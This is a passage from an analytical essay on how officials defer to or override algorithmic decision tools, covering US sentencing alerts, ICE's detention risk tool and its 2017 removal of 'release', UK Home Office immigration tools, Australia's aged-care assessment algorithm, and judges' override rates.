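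This reduces the standard deviation to 5.3 months, or 0.88 of its original size. If the court recomputes the limit from the new sentences, the new limit is 1.5 × 5.3, or about 7.9 months, and sentences of 15 and 33 months now trigger alerts. The table shows the standard deviation, as a share of its original size, as the court keeps repeating this process.

| Limit, in standard deviations | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | After 5 | Eventually |
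|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0 |

With a limit of 1.5, the permitted range settles at about 17 to 31 months. A judge who wants to give 16 months can do so at first but eventually gets an alert, although nobody has changed the rule. The share of judges who must change their preferred sentence rises from 13% to 23%.

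If the limit is set at one standard deviation, it keeps shrinking toward zero. When every sentence lies within the limit and most lie well inside it, their standard deviation must be smaller than the limit. Each new limit is therefore tighter than the last, and in the end every judge gives a sentence of 24 months.

The calculation makes the strong assumption that every judge gives in to every alert, moves her sentence only as far as the limit and keeps her original preferences. It also assumes that the court replaces the whole case pool with the latest sentences each time. If the pool kept older cases, the spread would shrink more slowly, and if some judges always stood firm, it would not reach zero even with the tightest limit. But judges who see only a narrow range of sentences may come to think of it as normal, which would make the spread shrink faster.

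The direction of the alerts makes little difference in this example. If supervisors questioned only the lenient sentences, with the same limit of 1.5 standard deviations, the average sentence would eventually rise by only about a week.

A fixed percentage threshold like the one in the Jiangsu example doesn't tighten in this way, because 30% of 24 months is 7.2 months however close together the sentences are. A court that prefers standard deviations could calculate them from sentences that judges gave before the alerts began. Those sentences would become outdated after a few years, so the court might also need to let some judges work without alerts and use their sentences for comparison.

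Whether a narrower range of sentences is good depends on why the range was wider before. If it was wider because judges' temperaments differ, defendants now get more equal treatment. But if some judges were responding to facts that the software doesn't record, such as real remorse, the alerts remove differences that ought to exist. The spread of sentences alone can't show which of these is happening.

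### American judges singled out by their numbers

Officials can put judges under this kind of pressure without machine prediction, using only a usual outcome and a list of the judges who depart from it. American governments have done this to three kinds of judge, with very different levels of job security.

Federal trial judges have life tenure. In 2003, when the sentencing guidelines were still binding, Congress passed the PROTECT Act, which made it harder for them to sentence below the guideline range. The act also required courts to send their sentencing records to the Sentencing Commission and gave Congress access to those records. Attorney General John Ashcroft then told prosecutors to notify Justice Department headquarters of many of the lenient sentences they had opposed. Chief Justice William Rehnquist warned that collecting information on individual judges' decisions could look like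 an attempt to intimidate them.

Lenient departures that prosecutors hadn't asked for became less common. But the same law narrowed the grounds for them and required appeal courts to review them more strictly, so it's hard to know how much of the fall came from the reporting. These judges had secure jobs, but one who hoped for promotion to an appeal court could still lose that chance.

The administrative law judges who decide disability benefit appeals work for the Social Security Administration, the agency whose decisions they review, though the law protects their independence. After a 1980 law called for more review of the judges' decisions, the agency singled out those who granted benefits unusually often and checked their awards. A high grant rate could mean that a judge was careless or that she had stronger cases, and the agency couldn't tell which from the rate alone.

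The judges' association sued, and in *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler* (1984) a federal court found that the agency's focus on grant rates had created "an untenable atmosphere of tension and unfairness". The court said this violated the spirit of the law protecting the judges' independence, but it didn't issue an order against the agency, which had already changed the programme.

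Immigration judges have the least job security of the three, because they work for the Justice Department and the attorney general can remove them. Outside researchers publish asylum grant and denial rates for individual judges, so a supervisor can find the outliers without special software. These rates are cruder than Wu's figures because they don't adjust for factors such as applicants' countries of origin or whether they had a lawyer.

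The department dismissed dozens of immigration judges in 2025, often without giving a reason. Some had granted asylum far more often than their colleagues, and critics suspected that this was why they lost their jobs. Without stated reasons, the suspicion is hard to confirm, but the remaining judges can't rule it out, so a judge with a high grant rate may feel pressure to lower it even if nobody has mentioned her rate to her.

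## What happened when US immigration enforcement removed "release" from its tool?

Immigration judges usually meet a detained immigrant only after an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officer has decided to hold him. ICE officers have even less independence than those judges, because a supervisor reviews their every custody decision. Since 2012, officers and supervisors have used the Risk Classification Assessment, a tool that recommends whom to detain. On 5 June 2017, ICE changed the tool so that it no longer recommended release, and the share of people released fell by about half.

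### How the tool reaches a recommendation

The law requires ICE to detain some people, such as those with certain convictions. ICE can hold the others without bond, release them on a bond of at least $1,500, or release them without one. The regulations require ICE to decide case by case, based on whether the person is dangerous or likely to abscond.

Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, reconstructed the tool's rules from documents that they obtained by suing the government. ICE began a pilot in Baltimore and Washington in July 2012 and had extended the tool to the whole country by the end of January 2013. An assessment has five steps:

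1. The officer asks about special vulnerabilities, such as a serious illness, pregnancy or sole care of a child.
2. The software checks whether the law requires detention.
3. It scores the danger to public safety, mostly from criminal records.
4. It scores flight risk, mostly from the person's answers in an interview.
5. It converts each score into low, medium or high and looks up the recommendation for that combination.

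The original tool had four possible outputs: release, detention with an offer of bond, detention without bond, and "supervisor to determine". The officer records whether she agrees, and her supervisor makes the final decision. A supervisor who overrides a recommendation must type a justification. "Supervisor to determine" contains no recommendation, so the supervisor can choose any outcome without justifying it.

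Suppose that in 2013 ICE arrested a man whom the police had charged with drunk driving. The charge gave him 7 points for danger, even without a conviction, which made him a medium risk. For flight risk, he got 2 points for having no stable address and 1 because the same charge counted as evidence of alcohol abuse, and he lost 1 for having valid identification. That left him with 2 points, the minimum for a high flight risk. The tool would have recommended detention with a bond of $9,000, or $1,000 for each of his nine danger and flight risk points.

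His local ICE office might have ignored that figure. Some offices detained everyone with a drunk-driving charge, and others set a standard bond of $25,000. Headquarters told them all that the tool did not replace local policy.

### Three sets of rules in three years

In February 2013 supervisors were overriding a quarter of the tool's recommendations. In January 2014 ICE changed the tool to fit their decisions instead of pressing them to comply. A memo to field offices predicted "a decrease in the number of times supervisors need to override". Most drug possession convictions now earned 4 points instead of 2, and the highest score that still counted as low danger fell from 4 to 3. Someone with one recent conviction therefore moved from low to medium danger. Evans and Koulish found no sign that ICE had checked whether such people committed new crimes after release. According to Vice's *ICE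 Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*, the override rate fell from nearly 22% in the first year to 7.6% after the 2014 changes. Most of that drop could have happened without supervisors changing their decisions.

In February 2015 ICE rewrote the rules again to match President Obama's new enforcement priorities. The table shows what the tool recommended for people whom ICE was free to release and who had no special vulnerability. "Bond" means detention with an offer of bond, and "detain" means detention without one.

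| Danger | Flight risk | From 2012 | From January 2014 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low | Medium | Supervisor | Release | Supervisor |
| Low | High | Bond | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Medium | Low | Supervisor | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Medium | Medium | Supervisor | Supervisor | Detain |
| Medium | High | Bond | Bond | Detain |
| High | Low | Bond | Bond | Detain |
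| High | Medium | Bond | Detain | Detain |
| High | High | Bond | Detain | Detain |

The 2015 version never recommended bond. Supervisors could still set one by overriding the tool, but in the New York area they almost stopped doing so. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans 2020) reports 559 detained people with a bond in 2014, 45 in 2015 and one in 2016. The number of people detained also fell, but only by about 60%. The new priorities also changed whom ICE arrested, so the tool may not explain the whole drop in bonds.

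The scoring also changed. Anyone who had entered without authorisation since 1 January 2014 now got 14 points for flight risk, and 9 points were enough for a "high" rating. The tool stopped counting whether someone had absconded before. Some people benefited, because minor traffic offences no longer added points and long-settled immigrants without a record could more easily get a low flight-risk rating.

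Evans and Koulish conclude that the tool had become a way to detain the migrants the government least favoured under the label of risk. An elected government may decide which immigrants to pursue first, but a recent arrival isn't necessarily more likely to abscond. A supervisor who saw "high flight risk" would have had to check the individual factors to learn that the rating reflected an entry date.

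The scoring of drunk driving suggests that the designers knew the difference. When the tool was used to set the security level of someone's detention, it left out the extra points and scored the offence at its ordinary, low severity.

### The change of 5 June 2017

In January 2017 President Trump ordered an end to "catch and release", the practice of freeing immigrants while their cases were pending. ICE changed the tool just over four months later. Hausman (2025) reports in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* that the tool could no longer recommend release and that it referred cases to a supervisor two-thirds less often. After the change, it recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

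Hausman compared decisions made just before 5 June with those made just after, a method called regression discontinuity in time. People whom ICE assessed in late May should closely resemble those it assessed in mid-June. The presidential order was already months old, so it can't easily explain a sudden change on that date.

Releases, with or without bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, even though the tool now gave that recommendation far more often. Supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release, which cancelled some of the officers' resistance.

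Releases can halve even when officials barely change how they respond to each kind of advice. In an invented example that fits the pattern Hausman reports, officials release 40% of the people the tool recommends for release, 25% of those it refers to a supervisor, and 2% of those it recommends for detention. After the change, the last figure rises to 3%.

| Tool's output | People before | Released | People after | Released |
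|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 60 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Supervisor to determine | 240 | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Detain | 700 | 14 | 920 | 28 |
| Total | 1,000 | 98 | 1,000 | 48 |

In this example, most of the fall in releases comes from the missing referrals. If ICE had removed "release" but left referrals unchanged, releases would have fallen only from 98 to about 83. The real proportions may differ, but officers had already been rejecting well over half of the tool's recommendations to release, so removing that option alone could have only a limited effect. With fewer referrals, more releases needed a written justification.

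The main limit of the study is that ICE changed the flight-risk scores at the same time. ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy* reports the plaintiffs' claim in a later lawsuit that the new version rated long-standing residents as high risks. Some officers may have detained people because of these new scores, not because the tool had stopped recommending release, and Hausman could not separate the two effects. The data also lacked demographic information, so Hausman could not test whether the change affected some nationalities or racial groups more than others.

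The study also doesn't show whether officers trusted the tool, wanted to avoid blame or took the new version as an order. This made little difference to ICE's leaders, because all three would have increased detention. But officers who took the change as an order would probably have obeyed a memo too, so for them the software would have been mostly a way to deliver the order.

### Why the tool didn't triple detentions

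Press reports gave a much larger figure, saying that detentions of people without criminal records tripled in 2017. Above the Law's *ICE Rigged Its Vetting Tool* (2018) said the software change had "caused detentions to triple". But the number of detentions depends on how many people ICE arrests as well as on the share it releases. In February 2017 the homeland security secretary told officers to treat all immigration violations alike, and ICE then arrested many people it would previously have left alone.

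Hausman's estimate is far too small to account for a tripling. If releases fall from 10% to 5%, detentions rise from 90% to 95% of decisions, an increase of about 6% for the same number of arrests. The effect could have been larger for people without a record, but detentions in any group could triple without more arrests only if ICE had previously detained no more than a third of that group. Koulish and Evans found that from February 2015, ICE in New York was already detaining about two-thirds of the people whom the tool rated low on both risks. Detaining all of them would have increased detentions in that group by half.

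The timing doesn't fit either. People with two low ratings made up about 15% of those whom ICE held without bond in New York at the end of the Obama administration. Their share doubled soon after the January inauguration, months before ICE changed the tool.

### Who was steering whom?

The 2014 changes suggest that officers also influenced the tool. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, examined 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016, a period in which ICE used 19 versions. In a version from around the 2012 election, officers disagreed with the tool in about 33% of cases where it rated someone a low danger and 18% where it rated someone a high danger. In the version ICE was using before the 2016 election, those rates were about 20% and less than 2%. ICE had largely removed the disagreements over people the tool rated a high danger, but many officers still thought it too lenient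 towards the rest.

Koulish and Calvo call this gap punitive bias, which may be too strong a term. They attribute to officers' attitudes any part of the gap that differences in caseload, timing and ratings don't explain. But some officers may have known something worrying about a person that the tool didn't score.

Politics seems to have played a part. On 26 September 2016 the ICE officers' union endorsed Donald Trump. Over a 44-day period, officers disagreed with 26% of low-danger ratings, but the rate was 43.5% on the day after the endorsement and 53.1% the day after that. Those two days probably cover only a few hundred cases, but it's hard to see why the immigrants themselves would have become so much more dangerous that week.

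In New York, supervisors' override rate for people the tool rated a low danger rose from about 15% in February 2017 to almost 40% in May. It fell sharply in June, when the tool stopped recommending release. Koulish and Evans argue that officers had in effect trained the algorithm, and that ICE then made their practice official.

The order of events supports that account, but the secretary's memos went out in February, so supervisors may have rejected the old recommendations simply because their superiors had told them to be stricter. In that case, headquarters steered them first through memos and later through the software.

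Hausman's method measures the sudden break on 5 June and leaves out any gradual fall in the preceding months. The estimated halving is therefore the effect of the new version on officials who had already started to release fewer people, and it may understate how much the whole policy reduced releases.

### How the change became public

The policy of ending "catch and release" was public, but the change to the software was not known publicly until Reuters revealed it in June 2018, a year after it took effect. According to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*, the Department of Homeland Security then confirmed that it had removed the "release" recommendation so that ICE's processes would match the president's order.

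Under the new version of the tool, an officer and a supervisor still considered each person and could choose release, so ICE was formally complying with its duty to decide each case individually. A written order against releasing anyone would have openly conflicted with that duty.

Evans and Koulish report that detained people, their lawyers and the immigration judges who reviewed their detention did not receive the tool's results, so they couldn't see what had changed. When the researchers asked for the tool's scoring rules in 2014, the government replied that it had no such records. The researchers sued in 2016 and signed a settlement on 19 January 2017, the day before President Trump took office.

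The documents also show what looks like a coding error. The tool treated detention as mandatory for people facing deportation for violating a protection order, although Congress had not listed that as a ground for mandatory detention. Evans and Koulish think this may have affected thousands of people, whose paperwork would have said they had no right to a bond hearing.

The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) requested records about the 2017 change in July 2018 and sued in December after ICE had given it almost nothing. An analyst had to work out the history from a spreadsheet of individual cases. In a declaration that NYCLU lawyers filed in 2020, the analyst concluded that the tool stopped recommending bond in about February 2015 and release in about June 2017.

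### What the New York lawsuit achieved

In 2020 the NYCLU and The Bronx Defenders, a public defence organisation, brought a class action, *Velesaca v. Decker*, for people held without bond by ICE's New York office. They argued that the office had a secret no-release policy that violated immigration law and the constitutional right to due process. Midpage's *Velesaca v. Wolf* (2020), a summary of the case under a later name, describes an analysis by Hausman, who was supporting the plaintiffs, showing that releases in New York fell from about 30–40% in 2013–2014 to 1–2% in 2018–2019. Bond was also lost during that period, in 2015, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of the 2017 change alone.

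The court granted a preliminary injunction that year. According to the ACLU's *NYCLU and Bronx Defenders Statement on Preliminary Injunction in No-Release Lawsuit*, the court ordered the office to drop the policy and assess people individually within 48 hours of arrest. The plaintiffs soon returned to court, alleging that ICE was still using the altered tool.

The two sides settled in March 2022. According to Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022), ICE agreed to train officers, report quarterly on its decisions, write its reasons on a worksheet, and not adopt a blanket no-release policy. The terms covered only people arrested by the New York office who had not yet had a bond hearing, and they did not require ICE to release anyone in particular.

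By the plaintiffs' count, the settlement hardly changed the results. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025) summarises a March 2025 motion alleging that the office released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025. The alleged detention rate was 99.8%, which implies about 500 decisions. President Biden was in office for most of those months, so a change of president had not been enough to restore releases.

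A federal judge has since ordered ICE to comply and kept it under monitoring until it does, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*. The lawsuits revealed the data and gave the court a way to check on the office. They were much less successful at getting people released, at least up to early 2025, and an office that must record its reasons can still detain everyone.

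### A tool that nobody was overseeing

ICE was still using the tool in the 2020s but had stopped managing it properly. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* reports that a June 2024 review by the department's inspector general found that officers had skipped the assessment for 33% of the people they detained. Nine of the 25 field offices completed fewer than three-quarters of their required assessments. The office responsible for the process had disbanded in January 2017, and ICE had never given its job to another office.

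When officers did use the tool, they still rarely rejected its advice to detain. In the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, it recommended detention for 339,478 people, and ICE released 3% of them. It isn't clear whether the current version can recommend release. In 2026, the NYCLU website still described a program that recommended detention for everyone, but that description may be several years old.

The inspector general also examined a sample of 266 people whom ICE had released against the tool's advice and found that officials had not properly justified 71% of the releases. Asking for better explanations is reasonable, since some of these people could have been dangerous. But it adds work only for officials who want to release someone against the tool's advice, because those who follow a recommendation to detain don't have to justify it.

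## How do other agencies make it hard for caseworkers to disagree with a tool?

The UK Home Office has a tool that tells immigration staff which cases to act on next. Like ICE's tool, it takes more work to disagree with than to agree with. Disagreement can be even harder for other officials. For about a year, border officers in Britain had no proper way to get a wrong record corrected, and aged-care assessors in Australia can almost never change the result their software computes.

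### A reason for every rejection

The Home Office developed Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) in-house for its immigration enforcement staff. The tool applies what the department calls business rules, each of which includes or excludes records that meet certain conditions and recommends the next action to consider. To give an invented example, a rule might select everyone whose last appeal has failed and who holds a valid passport, and recommend that staff consider returning them. Managers can narrow the results by their own priorities. The caseworker sees a list in order of priority and accepts or rejects each recommendation.

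Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* draws on training materials and other documents that the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests. Caseworkers must explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance, which makes it easier to switch to the tool's advice than away from it.

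The time spent explaining rejections adds up over a day. Suppose a caseworker gets 60 recommendations, thinks 12 of them are inappropriate and needs five minutes to explain each rejection. Rejecting all 12 takes an hour. If she rejects only the worst three, she saves 45 minutes, and her rejection rate is 5% instead of 20%.

The department has a reasonable case for asking staff to explain why they disagree with the tool. The people who write the rules can use the explanations to find rules that produce bad recommendations, and requiring a written reason for every acceptance would create a lot of paperwork. But if the department collects reasons only from staff who disagree, it doesn't learn why the others agreed, or whether they opened the file.

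### The Home Office's reply

The Home Office defended IPIC during a dispute over how much of this material it had to release. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information in the UK, ruled on the dispute in November 2024. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office made these points:

- IPIC only recommends which case a caseworker should take up next. It does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail.
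- Nobody trained it on data, and it does no profiling.
- A person reviews every recommendation where a decision would affect a migrant, and the department encourages staff to reject inappropriate ones.
- There are no targets for how many recommendations staff accept or reject.
- Accepting a recommendation does not set anything in motion until someone also enters the action in the main casework system.

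The last point is a safeguard, because it gives the caseworker another chance to stop. The lack of accept or reject targets is less reassuring, because a target for the number of cases completed would also favour the quicker choice. Privacy International believes that staff work under "punishing targets" and backlogs, though it gives no figures.

IPIC wasn't trained on earlier decisions, so it can't learn a bias from them. But this also makes the tool easier to steer. A trained model tends to repeat what officials did before, whereas someone at head office can quickly send caseworkers after a new group by writing a rule. The Home Office's argument for secrecy suggests that IPIC has this use. The department told the ICO that details of the tool's filters and workgroups could reveal which types of cases it planned to prioritise in enforcement operations that it had not made public.

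The two sides also disagree about what the recommendations cover. Privacy International found references in the training materials to deportations, bail conditions and the EU Settlement Scheme, which let EU citizens stay in Britain after Brexit. The Commissioner read the unredacted documents and accepted the Home Office's narrower account.

Both descriptions could be accurate. A recommendation to review someone's bail conditions next doesn't determine the new conditions, but it affects whose conditions get attention. A caseworker can reject a case the tool recommends, but she can't object in the same way when it leaves out someone who urgently needs a review, because she may never learn that he exists.

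In ruling on whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the documents, the Commissioner relied on user guides to conclude that staff are free to reject recommendations. Such guides are good evidence of what the department tells its staff, but they reveal little about what a caseworker does late in the day with many recommendations still to review. Neither the ruling nor Privacy International's account includes a rejection rate.

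### The complaint of August 2025

On 18 August 2025 Privacy International asked the ICO to examine how the Home Office uses IPIC and a second tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool. In its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, the group argues that "design nudges" and inconsistent guidance lead caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. It claims that human review is so limited that some decisions may count as solely automated, which would breach UK data protection law.

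The Home Office uses the second tool in its quarterly reviews of people who must wear a GPS ankle tag while on immigration bail. The tool calculates a "harm score", which determines the minimum time a person stays on the tag, and recommends whether he should keep it or move to a carried device, which requires him to submit biometric data several times a day. The Home Office used the tool for more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023, or about 21 a day, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*.

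The main defence of IPIC is that it only puts work in order. That defence would not cover this tool, because a recommendation to keep someone on a tag concerns the outcome. If a score also sets a minimum period, a caseworker who thinks the tag has become pointless may have little room to remove it early.

Computer Weekly reported that the ICO was investigating. Privacy International wants an enforcement notice that would stop the Home Office from processing personal data with the two tools. An earlier complaint from the group led the ICO to issue a formal warning over the GPS tagging of asylum seekers. By the end of May 2026, the group had reported no outcome for the new complaint. Chiusi (2026) still described IPIC as opaque in *Automated Discrimination*, an October 2026 study for the Open Rights Group.

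### When the official can't correct the record

Officials sometimes accept a tool's logic but know that its data are wrong. Privacy International points out that Home Office records have listed thousands of people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. A rule that works as intended will still select the wrong person if his record shows his visa as expired when he has renewed it.

The Home Office's Helios system shows how hard such an error can be to fix. Helios is a platform for border control information, including watch lists, rather than a recommendation tool like IPIC. It replaced an older platform on 2 October 2024. A dedicated team had corrected errors in the old system in real time, but staff could not amend records in Helios themselves and had to rely on the owner of the original data to do so.

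The Home Office had not set up a proper way to reach those owners, according to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026). It also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it almost impossible to identify the record that needed correcting. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which no longer had the power to act on them. Other errors may have gone unreported because staff did not know how to report them. Border officers did not get a temporary reporting system until October 2025, more than a year after the launch.

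The ICO found that wrong information had led border staff to detain people for additional checks, and it reprimanded the Home Office in November 2026. The department had removed the people who corrected errors and not replaced them, which had much the same effect as a rule against corrections, though nothing suggests that it wanted to stop its officers from making them. A count of the reports that reached the right owner would also have made the data look far more accurate than they were.

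### Australian assessors who can't change the result

Australia's health department has gone much further and removed most overrides. An assessor asks an older person who wants government-funded care about matters such as health and daily life, and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. A rules-based algorithm then assigns the person a funding level. For Support at Home, the programme that pays for care at home, a second algorithm determines how urgently the person needs it.

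Since 1 November 2025 the assessor has had to accept both results, even if she thinks they are clinically wrong. According to HelloCare (2025), the department's manuals allow her to depart from a funding level only in a few situations, such as a move to end-of-life care. So the tool is no longer a decision aid in the ordinary sense, although a trained person still interviews the client at home.

The government removed the override deliberately. Officials questioned at a Senate inquiry said the decision was made before the 2024–25 budget, more than a year before the rule took effect. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that Senator David Pocock asked what the point of the assessors was if they couldn't override the algorithm and it took no account of their qualitative input. According to HelloCare, assessors got very little notice, and some felt they had become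 data entry clerks.

They may have more influence than that, because they still choose which answers to record. If a client insists that he can shower alone but nearly falls on his way to the door, the assessor must decide which answer to give. An assessor who has learned which answers lead to more funding could use them to get the result she thinks is right, and no override figure would include the case. The Boston housing clerks did something similar when they taught favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies.

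The department argues in its defence that money for aged care is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently. This is a serious argument, because if the budget is fixed, a generous assessor helps her own clients at the expense of people she never meets. But consistency is worth much less if the levels themselves are wrong, and there is little evidence on whether they are.

Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* notes that nobody has studied how well the assessments predict the services people later need. The tool combines 11 established instruments, each with its own error rate. If each were wrong for 5% of people, independently of the others, 43% of people would have at least one wrong result (1 − 0.95¹¹). Many of those errors would be too small to change a person's funding level, but some would change it, and the assessor can no longer correct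 the level.

Accounts of the testing conflict. The department has cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 completed assessments that it used to adjust the algorithm. Aged Care Guide reports evidence to the Senate that the algorithm was never trialled before its rollout. These accounts could both be true. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, the trials involved earlier versions of the tool under earlier legislation, so the department had not tested the version whose results assessors now have to accept.

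The Ombudsman found in a report of 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman recommended a law letting officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were right, so the finding does not mean that most people got the wrong level.

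Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's aged care spokeswoman, introduced a bill that would let assessors change a result they judged inaccurate. The bill would also give everyone assessed since November 2025 the right to seek a new assessment (HelloCare, 2026). According to the petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, the Senate has passed a bill to restore human control and the government is blocking it in the lower house. A Senate committee also called for an override in November 2026 (Yesil Science, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, 2026). The government has promised a review process for exceptional circumstances from January 2027 and an independent review of the algorithms in the first half of that year.

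### What a low override rate can mean

Staff may rarely override a tool because it is usually right, because disagreeing is too hard, or because they don't notice its mistakes. An agency may still cite rare overrides as evidence that its tool works.

Suppose staff in three agencies each override 30 of every 1,000 recommendations. In the first agency, the tool was wrong 30 times, and staff corrected every mistake. In the second, it was wrong 200 times, and staff noticed every mistake but overrode only the 30 worst, because each override takes time or annoys a manager. In the third, it was also wrong 200 times, but staff trusted it so much that they noticed only 30 mistakes. The table shows what each agency would find if it collected more data. The numbers are invented, on the assumption that staff who decide without the tool's advice are always right.

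| Why overrides are rare | Override rate | Errors among accepted recommendations | Override rate if overriding costs nothing | Disagreement when staff decide before seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool is usually right | 3% | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Disagreement costs too much | 3% | 17.5% | 20% | 20% |
| Staff don't notice mistakes | 3% | 17.5% | 3% | 20% |

The second column of figures comes from an audit of accepted recommendations. Experienced staff would take a random sample of these cases, read each file in full and decide the case without knowing what the tool had recommended. Agencies often audit something else. The inspector general's sample of ICE cases covered only releases against the tool's advice, so it could not reveal wrongful detentions. The Home Office checks IPIC once a year by randomly sampling data from a feature or business rule. That can uncover a faulty rule,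 but it may miss cases where a caseworker accepts a recommendation that is wrong for that person, even though the rule behind it is sensible.

To tell the second agency from the third, the agency has to change the override burden and see whether the rejection rate changes, because an audit can't separate them. The Home Office could choose some teams at random and stop asking them to explain rejections, or ask them for a one-line reason whether they accept or reject the recommendation. If their rejection rate rose from 3% to 12% while other teams stayed at 3%, the burden had been suppressing a lot of disagreement. Someone would still have to check the additional rejections, because a few might be careless ones that having to explain had rightly discouraged.

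An agency can fill in the last column only if caseworkers record a decision before they see the advice. Caseworkers also make mistakes and disagree with each other. If two of them work separately on the same files and differ in 15% of cases, a 20% gap between staff and tool may mostly reflect hard cases. The agency should therefore give some files to two people to learn how much disagreement to expect without any tool.

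Ordinary computer logs are cheaper and could give an early warning. If a caseworker accepts a recommendation four seconds after it appears, she can't have read the file. If staff reject fewer recommendations whenever the backlog grows, and the mix of cases hasn't changed, they are probably accepting them to save time. The agency would also need a record of each version of the tool, because changing the tool can itself lower the rejection rate, as ICE's 2014 changes probably did.

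Where staff can't override a result, as in Australia, outcomes on review are a partial substitute. Aged Care Guide lists 92 decisions that reviewers affirmed and 132 that they varied or set aside. It also lists 215 requests that people withdrew and 102 in which the applicant had no legal standing. Reviewers changed 59% of the decisions they ruled on, but the share of all assessments that they would change is probably much lower, because people who ask for a review usually have a reason to think that something went wrong. Reviewers may also have changed some decisions because an assessor had entered a wrong answer, not because the algorithm was flawed.

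Overrides from before November 2025 could be more informative, if the department kept records of them. Independent clinicians could re-examine those cases without seeing either the computed level or the assessor's, and estimate how often the assessors were right to depart from the tool. Comparing funding levels before and after the change would be much less informative, because the new care programme began on the same day. The review route due in January 2027 won't settle the matter either, because it will be open only in exceptional circumstances and few people may use it even if the algorithm is often wrong.

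## Why do judges reject recommendations more often than agency officers?

Judges reject recommendations more often than agency officers mainly when a tool recommends detention. ICE officers rejected their tool's advice to release someone well over half the time, about as often as judges in Kentucky and Virginia reject similar advice. But ICE officers almost never rejected advice to detain someone, while judges in one American city rejected such advice about half the time.

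### Override rates by direction of the advice

Hausman collects several of the figures in the table below. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases in a large, unnamed mid-Atlantic city. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, studied 251,917 New York arraignments, where a tool advises judges by estimating whether a person will return to court. The Kentucky figure comes from the policy brief by Stevenson and Doleac (2018), who found that the median judge released only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail.

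| Setting | Who decides | Rejected advice to release or divert | Rejected advice to detain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE, before June 2017 | Officers under supervisors | Well over half | Almost never | Hausman |
| Mid-Atlantic city, 2016–2020 | Bail judges | 12% | 54% | Angelova and colleagues |
| Kentucky, after the 2011 reform | Bail judges | 63% (median judge) | No such advice | Stevenson and Doleac |
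| Virginia | Sentencing judges | 57% | 27% | Stevenson and Doleac, cited by Hausman |
| New York City, violent felonies, 2021–2023 | Arraignment judges | 70% | No such advice | Goh and colleagues |
| New York City, nonviolent felonies | Arraignment judges | 49% | No such advice | Goh and colleagues |
| New York City, misdemeanours | Arraignment judges | 17% | No such advice | Goh and colleagues |

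Virginia's tool could only recommend diversion, so the 27% refers to defendants whom judges diverted without a recommendation. In New York, judges who rejected the advice often chose something milder than jail. In violent felony cases where the tool recommended release without conditions, judges set bail or ordered detention 41% of the time. They rejected the recommendation in another 29% of these cases, mostly by ordering supervised release.

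The 12% may look out of line with the other courts because Angelova and colleagues count a defendant as released if he got out at any time before trial, even by paying bail. In Kentucky and New York, a judge who set bail was counted as rejecting the advice. About 37% of the released defendants in the mid-Atlantic city had faced a monetary condition. If that share was the same whatever the tool recommended, the stricter definition would raise the 12% to about 45%. It would also lower the share of advice to detain that judges rejected from 54% to about 34%, which is still far more than ICE officers rejected.

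Comparing the two institutions by their overall override rates would be misleading, because those rates depend on how often each tool recommends release or detention. The mid-Atlantic tool recommended release for about 84% of defendants, and judges overrode it in 18% of all cases. ICE supervisors were overriding a quarter of their tool's recommendations in February 2013, so by that measure they rejected recommendations more often than the judges did. But if the same judges had used a tool that recommended detention for 90% of people, and had treated each kind of recommendation as before, they would have overridden half of its recommendations.

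### One tool, two kinds of official

In the mid-Atlantic city, a pretrial services officer works on each case before the judge. The officer may recommend departing from the tool in specific situations, with a supervisor's approval. Officers did this in about 8% of cases, nearly always to recommend detention. Out of every 100 defendants, judges detained about 10 whom the tool recommended releasing and released about 9 whom it recommended detaining.

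Officers and judges therefore overrode the tool in favour of detention about equally often, and almost all the difference between them came from lenient overrides. No other study comes as close to comparing independent and supervised officials on the same tool and the same defendants. But judges read the officer's advice before deciding, so that advice may have prompted some of their strict overrides.

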